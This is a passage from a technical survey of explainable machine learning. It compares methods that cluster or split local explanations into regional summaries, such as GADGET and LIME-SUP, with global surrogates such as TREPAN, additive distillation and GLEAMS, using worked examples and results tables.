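4. In each cluster, make the explanation with the smallest total distance to the others the new centre. Reassign the explanations and repeat until the clusters stop changing.
5. Report each cluster's central explanation and the number of inputs in the cluster.

One of the two distances they offer adds a penalty for every pair of features that the explanations rank in opposite orders:

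distance = Σ wᵢ · wⱼ, over the pairs i, j in opposite orders

Here wᵢ is feature i's share in one explanation multiplied by its share in the other. Suppose one explanation gives income a share of 0.6, debt 0.3 and age 0.1. If another swaps the shares of income and debt, the distance is 0.18 · 0.18 = 0.0324. If it swaps debt and age instead, the distance is 0.03 · 0.03 = 0.0009. Disagreement about the most important features therefore increases the distance far more than disagreement about minor ones.

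Each central explanation belongs to a real input, as in submodular pick, but here it is also typical of its group, and the group's size shows how many inputs it represents. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on artificial data where only feature A mattered for half the inputs and only feature B for the rest. Using LIME explanations of 2,000 inputs, the method found a group of 953 in which A had a share of 0.93 and a group of 1,047 in which B had 0.95. With integrated gradients, the groups had 610 and 1,390 inputs, so the reported sizes can depend heavily on the local method.

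They also ran two surveys about a neural network trained on applications for home-equity credit. In the first, 55 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw bar charts of the importance scores for ten unnamed features, three of which were random noise. The workers chose three features to remove, and picked the noise features in 94% of cases. This shows that the method had correctly given the noise features low scores and that people could identify the lowest scores on a chart, but not that the groups helped, since a single global ranking might have worked equally well.

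In the second survey, 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared an explanation from Global Attribution Mapping with one from submodular pick with two explanations, and said which would more intuitively help them improve the model. About a third chose each method, and about a third had no preference. The survey recorded opinions rather than actual improvements to a model, but it gives no sign that practitioners valued the groups.

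The first step of the method also discards the signs of the slopes. In the electricity example, every building has slopes of 1 and 0.5 in absolute value, so temperature has a share of two-thirds and the number of people one-third in every explanation. All the distances between explanations are therefore zero, and the method can't separate air-conditioned buildings from heated ones, though clustering the signed slopes would.

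### Giving each input its region's importance

Amoukou and Brunel cluster a different kind of local score. They train one model on all the features and, for each feature j, another model without it. The score for feature j at each input is how much worse the second model's prediction is there. A clustering algorithm groups inputs with similar scores, and each input then receives its group's average scores. The procedure needs only a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so it also works for people who can't query f.

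In simulations with known answers, they counted how often the features that mattered for an input were among its highest-ranked ones. On a version of the two-part function with all coefficients equal to 1, clustering importance scores gave a rate of 97%, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for SHAP values. On a harder function with several interactions, the rate fell to 67%, compared with 44% for both alternatives. Clustering the raw inputs instead gave 89% on the easier function and 65% on the harder one, so the advantage of clustering importance scores shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.

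Their scores also cannot distinguish effects that differ only in sign. Their counterexample is f = x₂ · sgn(x₁), where sgn(x₁) is +1 or −1 according to the sign of x₁. It has the same form as the temperature term in the electricity function. Removing either feature produces a squared error of x₂² on both sides of x₁ = 0, so the two groups get identical scores.

They suggest adding the signed error to each row, but this doesn't fix the electricity example. The signed error there is s·x₁, which is 0.5 both for an air-conditioned building at a temperature of 0.5 and for a heated building at −0.5. Their squared errors also match, so the two buildings remain indistinguishable if they have the same number of people. Their slopes differ, so clustering on slope works better when the direction of an effect matters.

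A cluster of explanations also has no obvious description, because its members may lie far apart in the data. Amoukou and Brunel trained a decision tree to predict each input's cluster from its features. For the two-part function, the tree split first on the sign of x₆, which is the correct condition. Such a tree only approximates the clusters, so anyone who publishes its rules should also report how often they assign an input to the correct cluster.

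The published formula assigns a new input to the cluster with the smallest sum of distances from the input to its members, which favours small clusters. For example, if an input is at an average distance of 5 from a cluster of ten members and 1 from a cluster of 100, the sums are 50 and 100, so the formula chooses the smaller cluster even though it is farther away. Using the average distance would avoid this.

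### Splitting where a linear model fits badly

A decision tree can find the regions and describe them at the same time. Hu and colleagues' LIME-SUP first fits one linear model to f's outputs over all the data. It then tries splits such as "income below 30,000", fits a new linear model on each side, and keeps the split that reduces the total error most. It repeats this within each region until the linear models fit well enough or the tree reaches a set depth. A second version instead looks for splits where the slopes of f change.

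On the electricity function, the first version would split on the type of building and then stop, because a linear model fits each half perfectly. Hu and colleagues compared it with K-LIME on 50,000 simulated cases, in which six features affected the outcome through a mixture of linear, curved and interacting terms. The black box was a boosted tree model. These are the results on test data, with eight regions for every method, and on a bank's data about loan defaults:

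| | R², simulated data | R², loan data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME-SUP, splitting on fit | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| LIME-SUP, splitting on slopes | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Best version of K-LIME | 0.68 | 0.59 |

LIME-SUP fitted better than K-LIME, even within K-LIME's own clusters. The simulated inputs had no natural clusters, which put K-LIME at a disadvantage, but the gap was just as large on real loan data. LIME-SUP's tree was also easier to interpret. It never split on the feature with a purely linear effect, and it split on a feature whose value changed the slopes of two others.

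### Splitting to make a feature's curves alike

A linear model can fit badly because f is curved, even if every input has the same curve. Methods that look specifically for interactions therefore compare whole curves.

The separate curves that Goldstein and colleagues drew for each observation are called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. For building i in the electricity example, the curve for temperature is

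fᵢ(v) = sᵢ·v + 0.5·x₂ᵢ

where v is the temperature tried. The average of these curves, the partial dependence curve, is flat.

An earlier method called VINE clusters curves with similar slopes, which would separate the two types of building. For each cluster, it then looks for one split on a feature that roughly separates that cluster from the rest. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) show in *REPID* that the resulting rules often overlap, because VINE finds a separate rule for each cluster. The user also has to choose the number of clusters. In one of their examples, two clusters gave a sensible division, but starting with five produced groups that still mixed curves of different shapes.

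REPID searches directly for the split that makes the curves on each side most alike, so it doesn't need the clustering stage. It handles one feature at a time, so temperature and humidity may each have their own regions. In 2023, Herbinger and colleagues extended it to GADGET, which finds one set of regions for several features together. GADGET can also use slopes or SHAP values in place of curves.

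GADGET's measure of heterogeneity starts from the local effect hᵢ(v) of feature j for input i at the value v. With ICE curves, this is the curve minus its own average height. The subtraction matters because a crowded building uses more electricity at every temperature, which raises its curve without changing the shape. For a region A, the measure adds up the squared distances from the region's average curve:

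Rⱼ(A) = Σᵥ Σᵢ (hᵢ(v) − average of h(v) in A)²

The inner sum runs over the inputs in A and the outer one over a grid of values of the feature. To split a region, GADGET tries every threshold t on every candidate feature z, and chooses the pair that minimises

Σⱼ [Rⱼ(part where z ≤ t) + Rⱼ(part where z > t)]

This sum runs over all the features whose effects the user wants to describe. GADGET then repeats the search inside each part.

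In a sample of two air-conditioned and two electrically heated buildings, with a temperature grid of −1, 0 and 1, the centred curves are v and −v, and their average is zero everywhere. Each building contributes 1 to R at each end of the grid, so R is 8. Splitting on building type, s, reduces R to 0. Splitting on the number of people, with one building of each type on either side, leaves 4 on each side, so the total is still 8. Over the whole population, the split on s reduces the variance of temperature's slope from 1 to 0. The summary is then exact, with f equal to x₁ + 0.5·x₂ for air conditioning and −x₁ + 0.5·x₂ for electric heating.

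The same search could run on a column of W if LIME's binning is turned off. LIME's default neighbourhood shrinks temperature's slopes to about +0.11 and −0.11, but the split on s would still remove their variance if sampling noise is small. But each region's average slope would be far too small, so it would be safer to use the weights only to find the regions and then fit a new linear model to f in each.

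SHAP values need to be recalculated inside each new region because they depend on averages over the data. In one example, the black box was a boosted tree model and the effect of one feature depended on up to three others. GADGET continued to the second level of splits in 87% of runs when the values were recalculated and in 10% when they were not.

### Testing for interactions before splitting

With many features, a search over every possible split takes longer and may find interactions that arise by chance in the sample. Herbinger and colleagues therefore add a procedure, PINT, to select the features that interact. It shuffles the outcomes in the training data to break their relation to the features, then retrains the model. Any heterogeneity that remains comes from noise and the way the features are distributed. After 100 or 200 repetitions, PINT marks a feature as interacting if its heterogeneity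 in the original model exceeds 95% of the values from the retrained models.

In a simulation, the outcome depended on an interaction between x₁ and x₂, and x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂. PINT correctly excluded x₃. Without PINT, GADGET also split on x₃ and sometimes on a feature that had no effect. When the outcome was pure noise, PINT marked about 5% of features as interacting, which is the expected rate.

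Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a detection procedure instead of a formal test, because shuffling the outcomes represents only one of many ways interactions can be absent. The false alarm rate can exceed 5% when features depend strongly on each other and a spurious interaction is easier to learn than the real effect. PINT also requires the training data and up to 200 rounds of retraining, so someone who can only send inputs to f can't use it.

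### Bicycle rentals and predicted reoffending

Herbinger and colleagues applied both steps to a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from ten features. PINT marked only the hour and whether the day was a working day. Splitting the data once, into working days and other days, removed 88% of the heterogeneity in the effects of these two features. On working days, predicted rentals peak at rush hour and fall around noon and in the afternoon. On other days, the pattern is roughly reversed.

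They then added temperature to the candidates, although PINT had not marked it. GADGET split the working days again by temperature, which reduced the heterogeneity of the hour's effect by a further 15%, but that of temperature's own effect by only 3%. A feature can therefore be useful for defining regions even if its own curves look alike, and a filter based on those curves can miss it.

Their other case concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They used data on 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants to train a support vector machine to predict whether a defendant's COMPAS risk score was high or low. In the average curves, predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American defendants than for Caucasian defendants, and only slightly higher for women than for men. GADGET then split the defendants into four regions by age, at about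 32, and by number of previous crimes, which removed 86% of the heterogeneity.

The differences by ethnicity and gender were small for younger defendants with many previous crimes and for older ones with few. They were larger for younger defendants with few previous crimes and older ones with many. The average had understated a possible bias concentrated in these last two groups.

Part of this pattern could come from the scale of the output. If the predicted risk is already close to 0 or 1, no feature can change it much, so differences will be largest for defendants in the middle. Repeating the analysis on log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, would help separate the two explanations. But the larger differences in predicted risk for those defendants are still real. These differences describe the researchers' model, not COMPAS itself, which the researchers could not examine.

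### Deciding which splits to keep

Reducing heterogeneity doesn't always make a summary more accurate, because one interaction can cause heterogeneity in the effects of two features. In the electricity example, the effect of temperature depends on the type of building, and vice versa. Splitting either effect into regions captures the whole interaction, so splitting the other would be redundant.

*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python package that checks for this. The package adds up the curves for all the features to produce a prediction, then measures the share of the variance in f's outputs that the prediction explains. It considers candidate splits one at a time, starting with the most useful, and rejects any that raises this share by less than one percentage point beyond the splits already accepted.

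For a neural network trained on the bicycle data, one global curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance. The package considered these splits:

| Feature whose curve is split | Gain by itself | Gain after accepted splits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 18.7 points | 18.7 points | Accepted |
| Temperature | 2.4 | 1.1 | Accepted |
| Humidity | 1.6 | 0.3 | Rejected |
| Year | 2.6 | −0.6 | Rejected |
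| Working day | 5.5 | −4.5 | Rejected |
| Wind speed | 0.1 | 0.0 | Rejected |

The final summary reproduced 90.2%. Splitting the effect of the working day would have helped on its own, but the curves for the hour already included the same interaction. Splitting the effect of the hour also reduced the typical distance between its individual curves and their average from 96 rentals to 55, which still left considerable variation within the regions.

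This percentage makes a regional summary easier to judge than a ranking of features, because it measures fidelity directly. On the electricity function, the global curves would reproduce 20% of the variance, and one split would raise this to 100%. The package stores the local effects in advance, so it doesn't need to query f again while it searches for splits. However, the percentage applies only to the inputs supplied, so a separate sample would test the chosen regions more fairly.

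### Building the regions into the predictor

If a few regional curves reproduce most of a black box's behavior, they might replace it. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) develops such a replacement, called a CALM. The method first uses a black-box model to help find regions for each feature, with GADGET's measure of heterogeneity and a selection rule like Effector's. It then fits the curves to the original data and uses their sum for prediction in place of the black box. Because the curves are the model itself, there is no separate explanation whose faithfulness must be checked.

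Each feature has its own regions. In the bicycle model, the hour has separate curves for working and non-working days, while humidity has a single curve because it does not interact with any other feature. A single tree for all the features would have split humidity too.

On 24 datasets, CALMs were never clearly less accurate than models with one curve per feature, and they needed only about eight extra curves on average. They closed a median of 37% of the accuracy gap to XGBoost on regression tasks and 31% on classification tasks. XGBoost was still clearly better on 11 of the 14 regression datasets, so replacing a black box with a CALM often reduces accuracy. A CALM also doesn't explain a black box that an organisation has to keep.

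### What there is to read, and how stable it is

Each split adds another set of curves. Herbinger and colleagues trained a random forest to detect spam from 57 features, then used a heterogeneity threshold and PINT to select 12 features for regional plots. GADGET found five regions, so the 12 plots, which they present as a reduction from 57, contain up to 60 curves. The other 45 features still have global effects, and a third of the heterogeneity in the selected features remained after the splits.

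Separate regions for each feature reduce repetition but make the curves harder to combine. In the bicycle CALM, the curves for temperature and year both change between 6 and 7 a.m. Moving an input from 6 to 7 a.m. therefore changes three contributions, but the curve for the hour shows only one. The other two add a jump of 36 to 334 rentals, which the plot marks with a dotted line and an arrow.

In a study, 25 people answered 54% of questions about the hour's effect correctly with these plots and 34% with heatmaps of pairs of features. The researchers did not vary the order of the two conditions, so practice may have affected the comparison.

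The regions can change when the data or settings change. Herbinger and colleagues simulated a function much like the electricity example and increased the correlation between the feature whose effect varied and the feature that determined the effect's direction. At correlations up to 0.7, GADGET always split first on the correct feature. At 0.9, with a neural network as the black box, it did so in 70% of runs using ICE curves, 97% using SHAP values and 100% using slopes. ICE curves require outputs for combinations of feature values that rarely occur in such data, and the network is unreliable for those combinations. Slopes measured over small intervals avoid most of them.

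The tree can be unstable even when the first split is right. In the simulation with up to three interacting features, the correct number of regions was 5, but GADGET returned between 3 and 15 across 30 runs when it used slopes on a boosted tree model.

The CALM researchers refitted their models on five overlapping parts of each dataset and compared the trees for all 376 features. For 71% of these features, all five trees used the same features for splitting. This figure includes features that had no split in any refit. The models add only about eight curves per dataset, so roughly half the features or more must have no split, and agreement about the actual regions could be much lower.

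Greedy splitting can also miss regions. Suppose the slope of temperature were s·t, where t is +1 for offices and −1 for homes, and all four combinations of s and t were equally common. Splitting on either s or t leaves equal numbers of +1 and −1 slopes on each side, so no single split reduces the variance, although splitting on both would reduce it to zero. A procedure that stops when the next split brings no improvement would keep one region with an average slope of zero. Readers could detect this failure from the remaining heterogeneity, so it should appear beside every regional curve.

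## When is it better to fit one global surrogate directly?

Dividing the data into regions is worthwhile only if a single simple model can't describe f everywhere, and the way to find out is to fit one. Fitting a global surrogate takes four steps:

1. Collect inputs, usually the training data without its labels.
2. Run f on each input and record the output.
3. Train a simple model g to predict those outputs.
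4. Measure the fidelity of g on inputs held back from step 3.

If f outputs class labels, fidelity can be the share of held-out inputs on which g and f agree. If f outputs a number, a common measure is

R² = 1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

An R² of 1 means g reproduces f exactly, and 0 means g does no better than always predicting f's average output. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares predictions with the true labels, so a faithful surrogate of an inaccurate model is also inaccurate.

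The usual argument against fitting one global surrogate directly, given in *NormLime*, is that simple models have too little capacity to imitate a neural network everywhere, so it is natural to fit many local ones and combine them. That is a good reason to keep several local models, but a weak reason to reduce them to one importance score per feature, because a list of scores can't predict f's output. Local linear models can also lack capacity. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the R² of LIME's local linear fits fell steeply as the researchers made the explained network more complex.

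*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) lists K-LIME and submodular pick as global surrogates. K-LIME qualifies because it gives a prediction for every input, using one global linear model for any input outside its clusters. Submodular pick returns several explanations with no rule for choosing between them on a new input, so step 4 is impossible.

### Decision trees

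An ordinary decision tree has fewer training examples for each split as it grows deeper. With 300 training examples, four levels of splits leave an average of fewer than 20 in each branch, too few to choose the next split reliably. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* pointed out that a surrogate tree can avoid this problem, because f can label as many new inputs as the user likes.

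The TREPAN algorithm uses at least 1,000 inputs to choose each split. To split the group of patients over 60 with high blood pressure, for example, it generates artificial patients who meet both conditions and has the network classify them. It draws each feature's values from that feature's distribution in the training data. A split can be a condition such as "at least two of these three statements are true", which often replaces several ordinary splits.

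TREPAN also chooses which branch to extend next, using this score:

(share of inputs that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity in the branch)

A branch that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04. One that receives 10% with 50% fidelity scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 splits to keep the trees readable. They tested the trees on real examples that neither the network nor the tree had seen:

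| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of a tree trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The trees that imitated the networks predicted the true labels better than trees trained on those labels with C4.5, a standard method, and they were smaller. On the protein-coding task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits, compared with 155 for the C4.5 trees. The paper doesn't give a baseline for its fidelity figures, which makes them harder to interpret. If a network gives the same answer for 60% of patients, a tree with no splits can agree with it 60% of the time by always giving that answer.

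### One curve per feature

An additive surrogate gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted additive models to neural networks by choosing the curves that minimise the average squared difference from the network's output. They built the curves from either splines, which are smooth, or many small trees, which can follow sudden jumps.

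Unlike a ranking, the curves can show whether a prediction rises or falls as a feature increases. Lenders often have to ensure that predicted risk only rises, or only falls, with a particular feature. For a network trained on credit data from FICO, the curves had the required direction for 15 of 16 such features. The exception was the number of months since the applicant last opened an account, where the curve rose instead of falling. Tan and colleagues checked this by changing the feature's value for each applicant and querying the network again. The output rose with the feature for 70% of applicants, so the fault was real, but the curve didn't show that the other 30% were different.

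Such curves can describe f and not merely the data. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, a revised version of this work, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023) trained a large and a small network on the same simulated data, generated by a known additive formula. An additive model trained on the data matched the formula almost perfectly, with an error of 0.02. The surrogates of the two networks had errors of 0.12 and 0.46, close to the networks' own errors of 0.14 and 0.46. Additive models could represent the formula, so the differences had to come from what the networks had learned.

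Correlated features make the curves harder to read. Tan and colleagues took data on bicycle rentals, doubled the recorded rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18, and retrained the network. The curve for temperature and the curve for how warm it felt then both had a bump in that range. These two features have a correlation of 0.988. The network may have used both, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network or the surrogate divided the effect between them.

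### Linear pieces

A piecewise linear surrogate can explain both single predictions and the whole model. In *GLEAMS* (2024), Visani, Stanzione and Garreau assume every feature has a known range, so the possible inputs fill a box. They spread points evenly through the box, query f at each one, and fit a linear model to the results.

If the fit is poor, GLEAMS looks for where the slopes change. It sorts the points by one feature and keeps a running total of the linear model's errors, each multiplied by the point's feature values. If one linear model fits the whole box, the errors look random and the total stays near zero. If the slopes change at some value, the errors before that value mostly push the total in one direction, so it peaks there. GLEAMS splits the box at the highest peak for any feature and repeats the process in each part until the linear model has an R² above 0.95 or there are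 too few points.

To explain a prediction, the user looks up the cell that contains the input and reads its slopes. This takes no further queries, and the cell's edges show exactly where the explanation applies, which LIME's don't. The global importance score for feature j averages the absolute slopes, weighted by the size of each cell:

Iⱼ = Σ (volume of cell / volume of box) · |slope of feature j in the cell|

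Weighting by volume can give a very different result from averaging over the data. Suppose a house-price model has a slope of 2 in the upper half of the floor-area range and 0 in the lower half, and only 1% of homes are in the upper half. Weighting by volume gives a score of 1, while averaging over homes gives 0.02. GLEAMS also requires continuous features. If a building's type were coded as −1 or +1, the evenly spread points would include values such as 0.3, which don't correspond to any building type.

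### When averaging local slopes gives the global fit

Under certain conditions, averaging the local slopes of f produces the same numbers as fitting one linear model to all the data. Take a single feature x with a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ, variance σ² and density p. The slope of the bell curve is p′(x) = −(x − μ)/σ² · p(x), so integrating by parts gives

average of f′(x) = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx = (1/σ²) ∫ (x − μ) f(x) p(x) dx

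The last expression is the covariance of x and f(x) divided by the variance of x, which is the formula for the slope of a least-squares line. This result is known as Stein's lemma. With several features and covariance matrix Σ, it becomes

average gradient of f = Σ⁻¹ · cov(x, f(x)) = coefficients of the global least-squares fit

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) applies the lemma to a neighbourhood around one input. It studies a version of LIME that has no bins, distance weights or limit on features, and that draws its altered copies from a Gaussian centred on the input. With enough copies, the weights of its linear fit equal the average gradient over the neighbourhood, which SmoothGrad also computes. *GLIME* (2023) adds that these weights approach the gradient at the input as the neighbourhood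 shrinks. The equality with the average gradient holds for a Gaussian of any width, so it also covers a neighbourhood as wide as the whole dataset, where the local fit is the global one.

Averaging local surrogates fitted on neighbourhoods of ordinary width gives much the same result as fitting one global surrogate. If the data are Gaussian and every local fit uses perturbed copies of its point with variance σ², the average of the local slopes equals the slope of a global fit to data with σ² added to each feature's variance.

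Real data are rarely Gaussian, and on non-Gaussian data the two methods weight the slopes differently. *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World* (Kunievsky, 2025) describes a theorem by Yitzhaki for one feature. The least-squares slope is still a weighted average of the slopes of f, but the weights are largest at the feature's mean and fall to zero at the ends of its range. If the feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope in the middle gets 1.5 times the weight it has in a plain average. For the same feature and f = x³, which is steepest at the ends, the average slope is 1 and the least-squares slope is 0.6.

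With skewed data, the average slope and the least-squares slope can even have opposite signs. Suppose x has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so most values are low and a few are very high, and let f = |x − 1|. The slope of f is −1 for the 63% of inputs below the mean and +1 for the rest, so the average slope is −0.26. But the least-squares slope is +0.47, because the few very high values strongly affect the fit. The average slope predicts how the average output changes if every x rises slightly, while the least-squares line gives the best linear predictions of f.

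Kunievsky shows that when there are several features, least squares estimates each feature's slope by giving more weight to groups in which that feature varies more. In the electricity example, suppose temperature ranges from −1 to 1 for air-conditioned buildings but only from −0.5 to 0.5 for heated ones. Its variance is four times as large in the air-conditioned group, so that group gets 80% of the weight and the global slope is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, although the average slope is zero. *Semiparametrically efficient estimation of the average linear regression function* (2018) studies an alternative that weights each group by its share of the population, which would give zero here. Kunievsky also finds that non-linear dependence between features can cause bias.

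A signed average of local slopes often adds little to a global linear fit, even though it needs thousands of times as many queries. The local slopes are more useful for showing how much the model's slopes vary across inputs. For independent Gaussian features with a variance of 1, the mean squared error of the global fit can't exceed the sum of the variances of the local slopes, so one linear model is enough if the slopes hardly vary.

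### Three surrogates for the electricity function

In the original version of f = s·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, with equal numbers of both building types, the global linear fit gives temperature a coefficient of 0 and the number of people a coefficient of 0.5. These equal the signed means of the local slopes, even though the features aren't Gaussian, because temperature has the same distribution in both building types.

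The linear fit also has an R² of 0.2, so the reader can see that it misses four-fifths of the variation in f. A reader given only an importance ranking gets no such warning. The R² doesn't show what is missing, but it gives the reader a reason to look, and adding the product s·x₁ as a feature would raise the R² to 1.

An additive surrogate does no better than the linear one, because its best curve for temperature is flat, like the partial dependence curve.

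A decision tree can represent the interaction, but a greedy tree may not find it. The tree looks for the split that most reduces the variance of f, and splitting on building type reduces it by nothing, because f averages zero for both types. Splitting on temperature doesn't help either, since f averages zero on both sides of any threshold. Only the number of people offers an immediate gain:

| Tree with four leaves | Variance of f explained |
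|---|---|
| Greedy: splits only on the number of people | 19% |
| Splits on building type, then on temperature | 60% |

In a finite sample, chance differences will eventually make a split on temperature or type look useful, and the next split can then reveal the interaction. By then the tree may already have several branches, and the algorithm has to find the same interaction again in each one. TREPAN's "at least two of three" conditions don't solve this, because its search starts from the best single split. A tree that fits a linear model in each part, as LIME-SUP does, can split on building type immediately because the slopes differ between types.

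### Fitted curves against averaged explanations

Tan and colleagues also compared their fitted curves with curves made from local explanations. To make a curve for temperature from SHAP values, they averaged the values for all inputs with a temperature of 10, then for all those with 11, and so on. They did the same with gradients multiplied by feature values. Adding up the curves for all the features gives a prediction, so they could measure the fidelity of every method in the same way. The table shows the typical difference from the network's output (root-mean-square error), so lower is better:

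| Data | Fitted curves (trees) | Averaged SHAP values | Averaged gradients | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Loan scores | 1.74 | 4.83 | 5.93 | 3.85 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 1.78 | 2.15 | 2.93 | 3.17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| FICO credit data | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The fitted curves had the lowest error on all five datasets. Tan and colleagues trained them to minimise the same error that the table reports, which gave them an advantage, but this is also a reason to use them when the summary needs to reproduce f. The gap in error ranges from almost nothing on the FICO data to nearly a factor of three on the loan data.

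Dependence between features may explain much of this variation. If the features are independent, the interactions cancel when SHAP values are averaged at each feature value, leaving exactly the best additive fit. Partial dependence gives the same curves. Large gaps must therefore come from correlated features or from errors in estimating the curves. On the electricity function, where the features are independent, averaged SHAP values also give flat curves for temperature and building type and the same R² of 0.2.

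On the loan data, the sums of the individual SHAP values predicted the true scores with an error of 1.99, compared with 5.10 for the averaged curves. The low error is expected, because the SHAP values for an input add up to f's prediction by definition, and f itself had an error of 1.91. The individual values can't replace f as a surrogate can, because computing them for a new input requires running f on it.

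Visani and colleagues compared GLEAMS with local methods on a different question: whether the features with large scores are also the ones that most change f's output when they vary across their whole range. These are the rank correlations for neural networks, where 1 is perfect:

| Data | LIME | SHAP | Partial dependence | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
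| House prices | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.36 |

GLEAMS beat LIME and SHAP on the wine data but did worse than both on the other two datasets, which have more features. In another test, on models that used only a known subset of the features, LIME identified more of that subset than GLEAMS did in all six comparisons. Visani and colleagues expect more points to help by allowing smaller cells, but they didn't test this. They also don't report how closely the surrogate matched f on the real datasets, so readers can't tell whether a bad fit caused the poor results.

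Other comparisons are mixed. Small trees fitted to f had higher fidelity than GLocalX's merged rules on three of four datasets. A few of ExplainReduce's local models often predicted f well, except on data such as Adult, where one linear model was a strong competitor.

### Queries and unfamiliar inputs

The methods differ in how often they query f, where they query it, and what a user can test afterwards:

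| Method | Queries to f | Inputs queried | What held-out data can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | One per training input | Real ones | Fidelity overall and for any group |
| TREPAN | Up to about 1,000 per split, plus checks on when to stop | Real ones and artificial combinations | Fidelity overall and in each leaf |
| GLEAMS | Probably 32,768 in total | Points spread evenly over the box | Fidelity overall and in each cell |
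| Averaged LIME weights | 5,000 per explained input | Altered copies of each input | Fidelity of each local model, but not of the average |

The GLEAMS paper gives the number of points as 15, but the number is probably 2¹⁵, because the algorithm couldn't split 15 points even once on the wine data. If so, fitting the whole surrogate takes about as many model evaluations as explaining seven inputs with LIME.

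The option that needs the least computation uses only real inputs, so it gives no information about f elsewhere. In the nine-cell grid from the discussion of zero scores, f equals 1 − x₁ exactly in the four cells that contain data. A linear surrogate fitted to the data recovers this formula with an R² of 1, whereas SHAP gave x₁ a score of zero. But the surrogate is wrong by 4 in each of the four corners, which contain no data. A linear model fitted evenly to all nine cells gives x₁ a slope of about +1.67, compared with −1 on the data alone.

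Both slopes are valid. Someone who wants to know how f treats real applicants should fit and test the surrogate on real applicants. Someone worried about unusual inputs, or about behavior the model's owner has hidden outside the data, has to query f there as well. A fidelity figure is meaningful only with a description of the inputs used to measure it.

### A faithful surrogate can be too large to read

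Craven and Shavlik warned that an accurate description of a network may require a very large tree. Tan and colleagues needed a tree with 64 leaves to match the fidelity of an additive surrogate for a network that predicts bicycle rentals, and the tree was too big to read even on a screen.

They then tested smaller surrogates on 50 people with some training in machine learning, each of whom saw only one. An additive model and a four-level tree used the same five features and had similar errors. Of the people who saw the additive model's curves, 75% described the peaks in demand in the morning and late afternoon, and 33% found an error in the data. None of those who saw the tree noticed the peaks, and 8% found the error. People took 17.5 minutes on average to use the tree, compared with 11.7 for the curves. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the smaller differences could be due to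 chance.

A linear model with two features was the quickest to use, at about five minutes, and most people could calculate with it correctly. But all of them said that demand rises with the hour, and none noticed the rush-hour peaks, because a straight line can't show them. A surrogate that is easy to read but has low fidelity can mislead people in this way. No group saw combined local explanations, so the study doesn't show whether people would have learned more from those.

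### High average fidelity can hide a small group

Suppose 99% of the buildings in the electricity example have air conditioning and 1% have electric heating. The global linear fit gives temperature a slope of 0.98 and has an R² of 0.97. But among the buildings with electric heating, the true slope is −1 and the surrogate's R² is about −2.1, so the surrogate is much worse there than predicting the group's average.

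Importance scores hide this group too, since the mean absolute slope is still 1. But the surrogate makes the problem easier to find, because its error on each held-out input is already known. In a sample of 1,000 buildings, about ten would be heated. Errors never exceed 0.02 for air-conditioned buildings but can reach 1.98 for heated ones, so sorting by error would put nearly all the heated buildings at the top. If the surrogate is a tree, users can also check each rule separately. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026), a tool for querying decision trees, defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer as the tree for inputs in that leaf.

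Sorting by error also shows where local explanations are worth the queries. Explaining the 20 worst-predicted buildings with LIME takes 100,000 queries, compared with five million for all 1,000. If the local fits hold building type fixed, their slopes would show that temperature has the opposite effect in the heated buildings.
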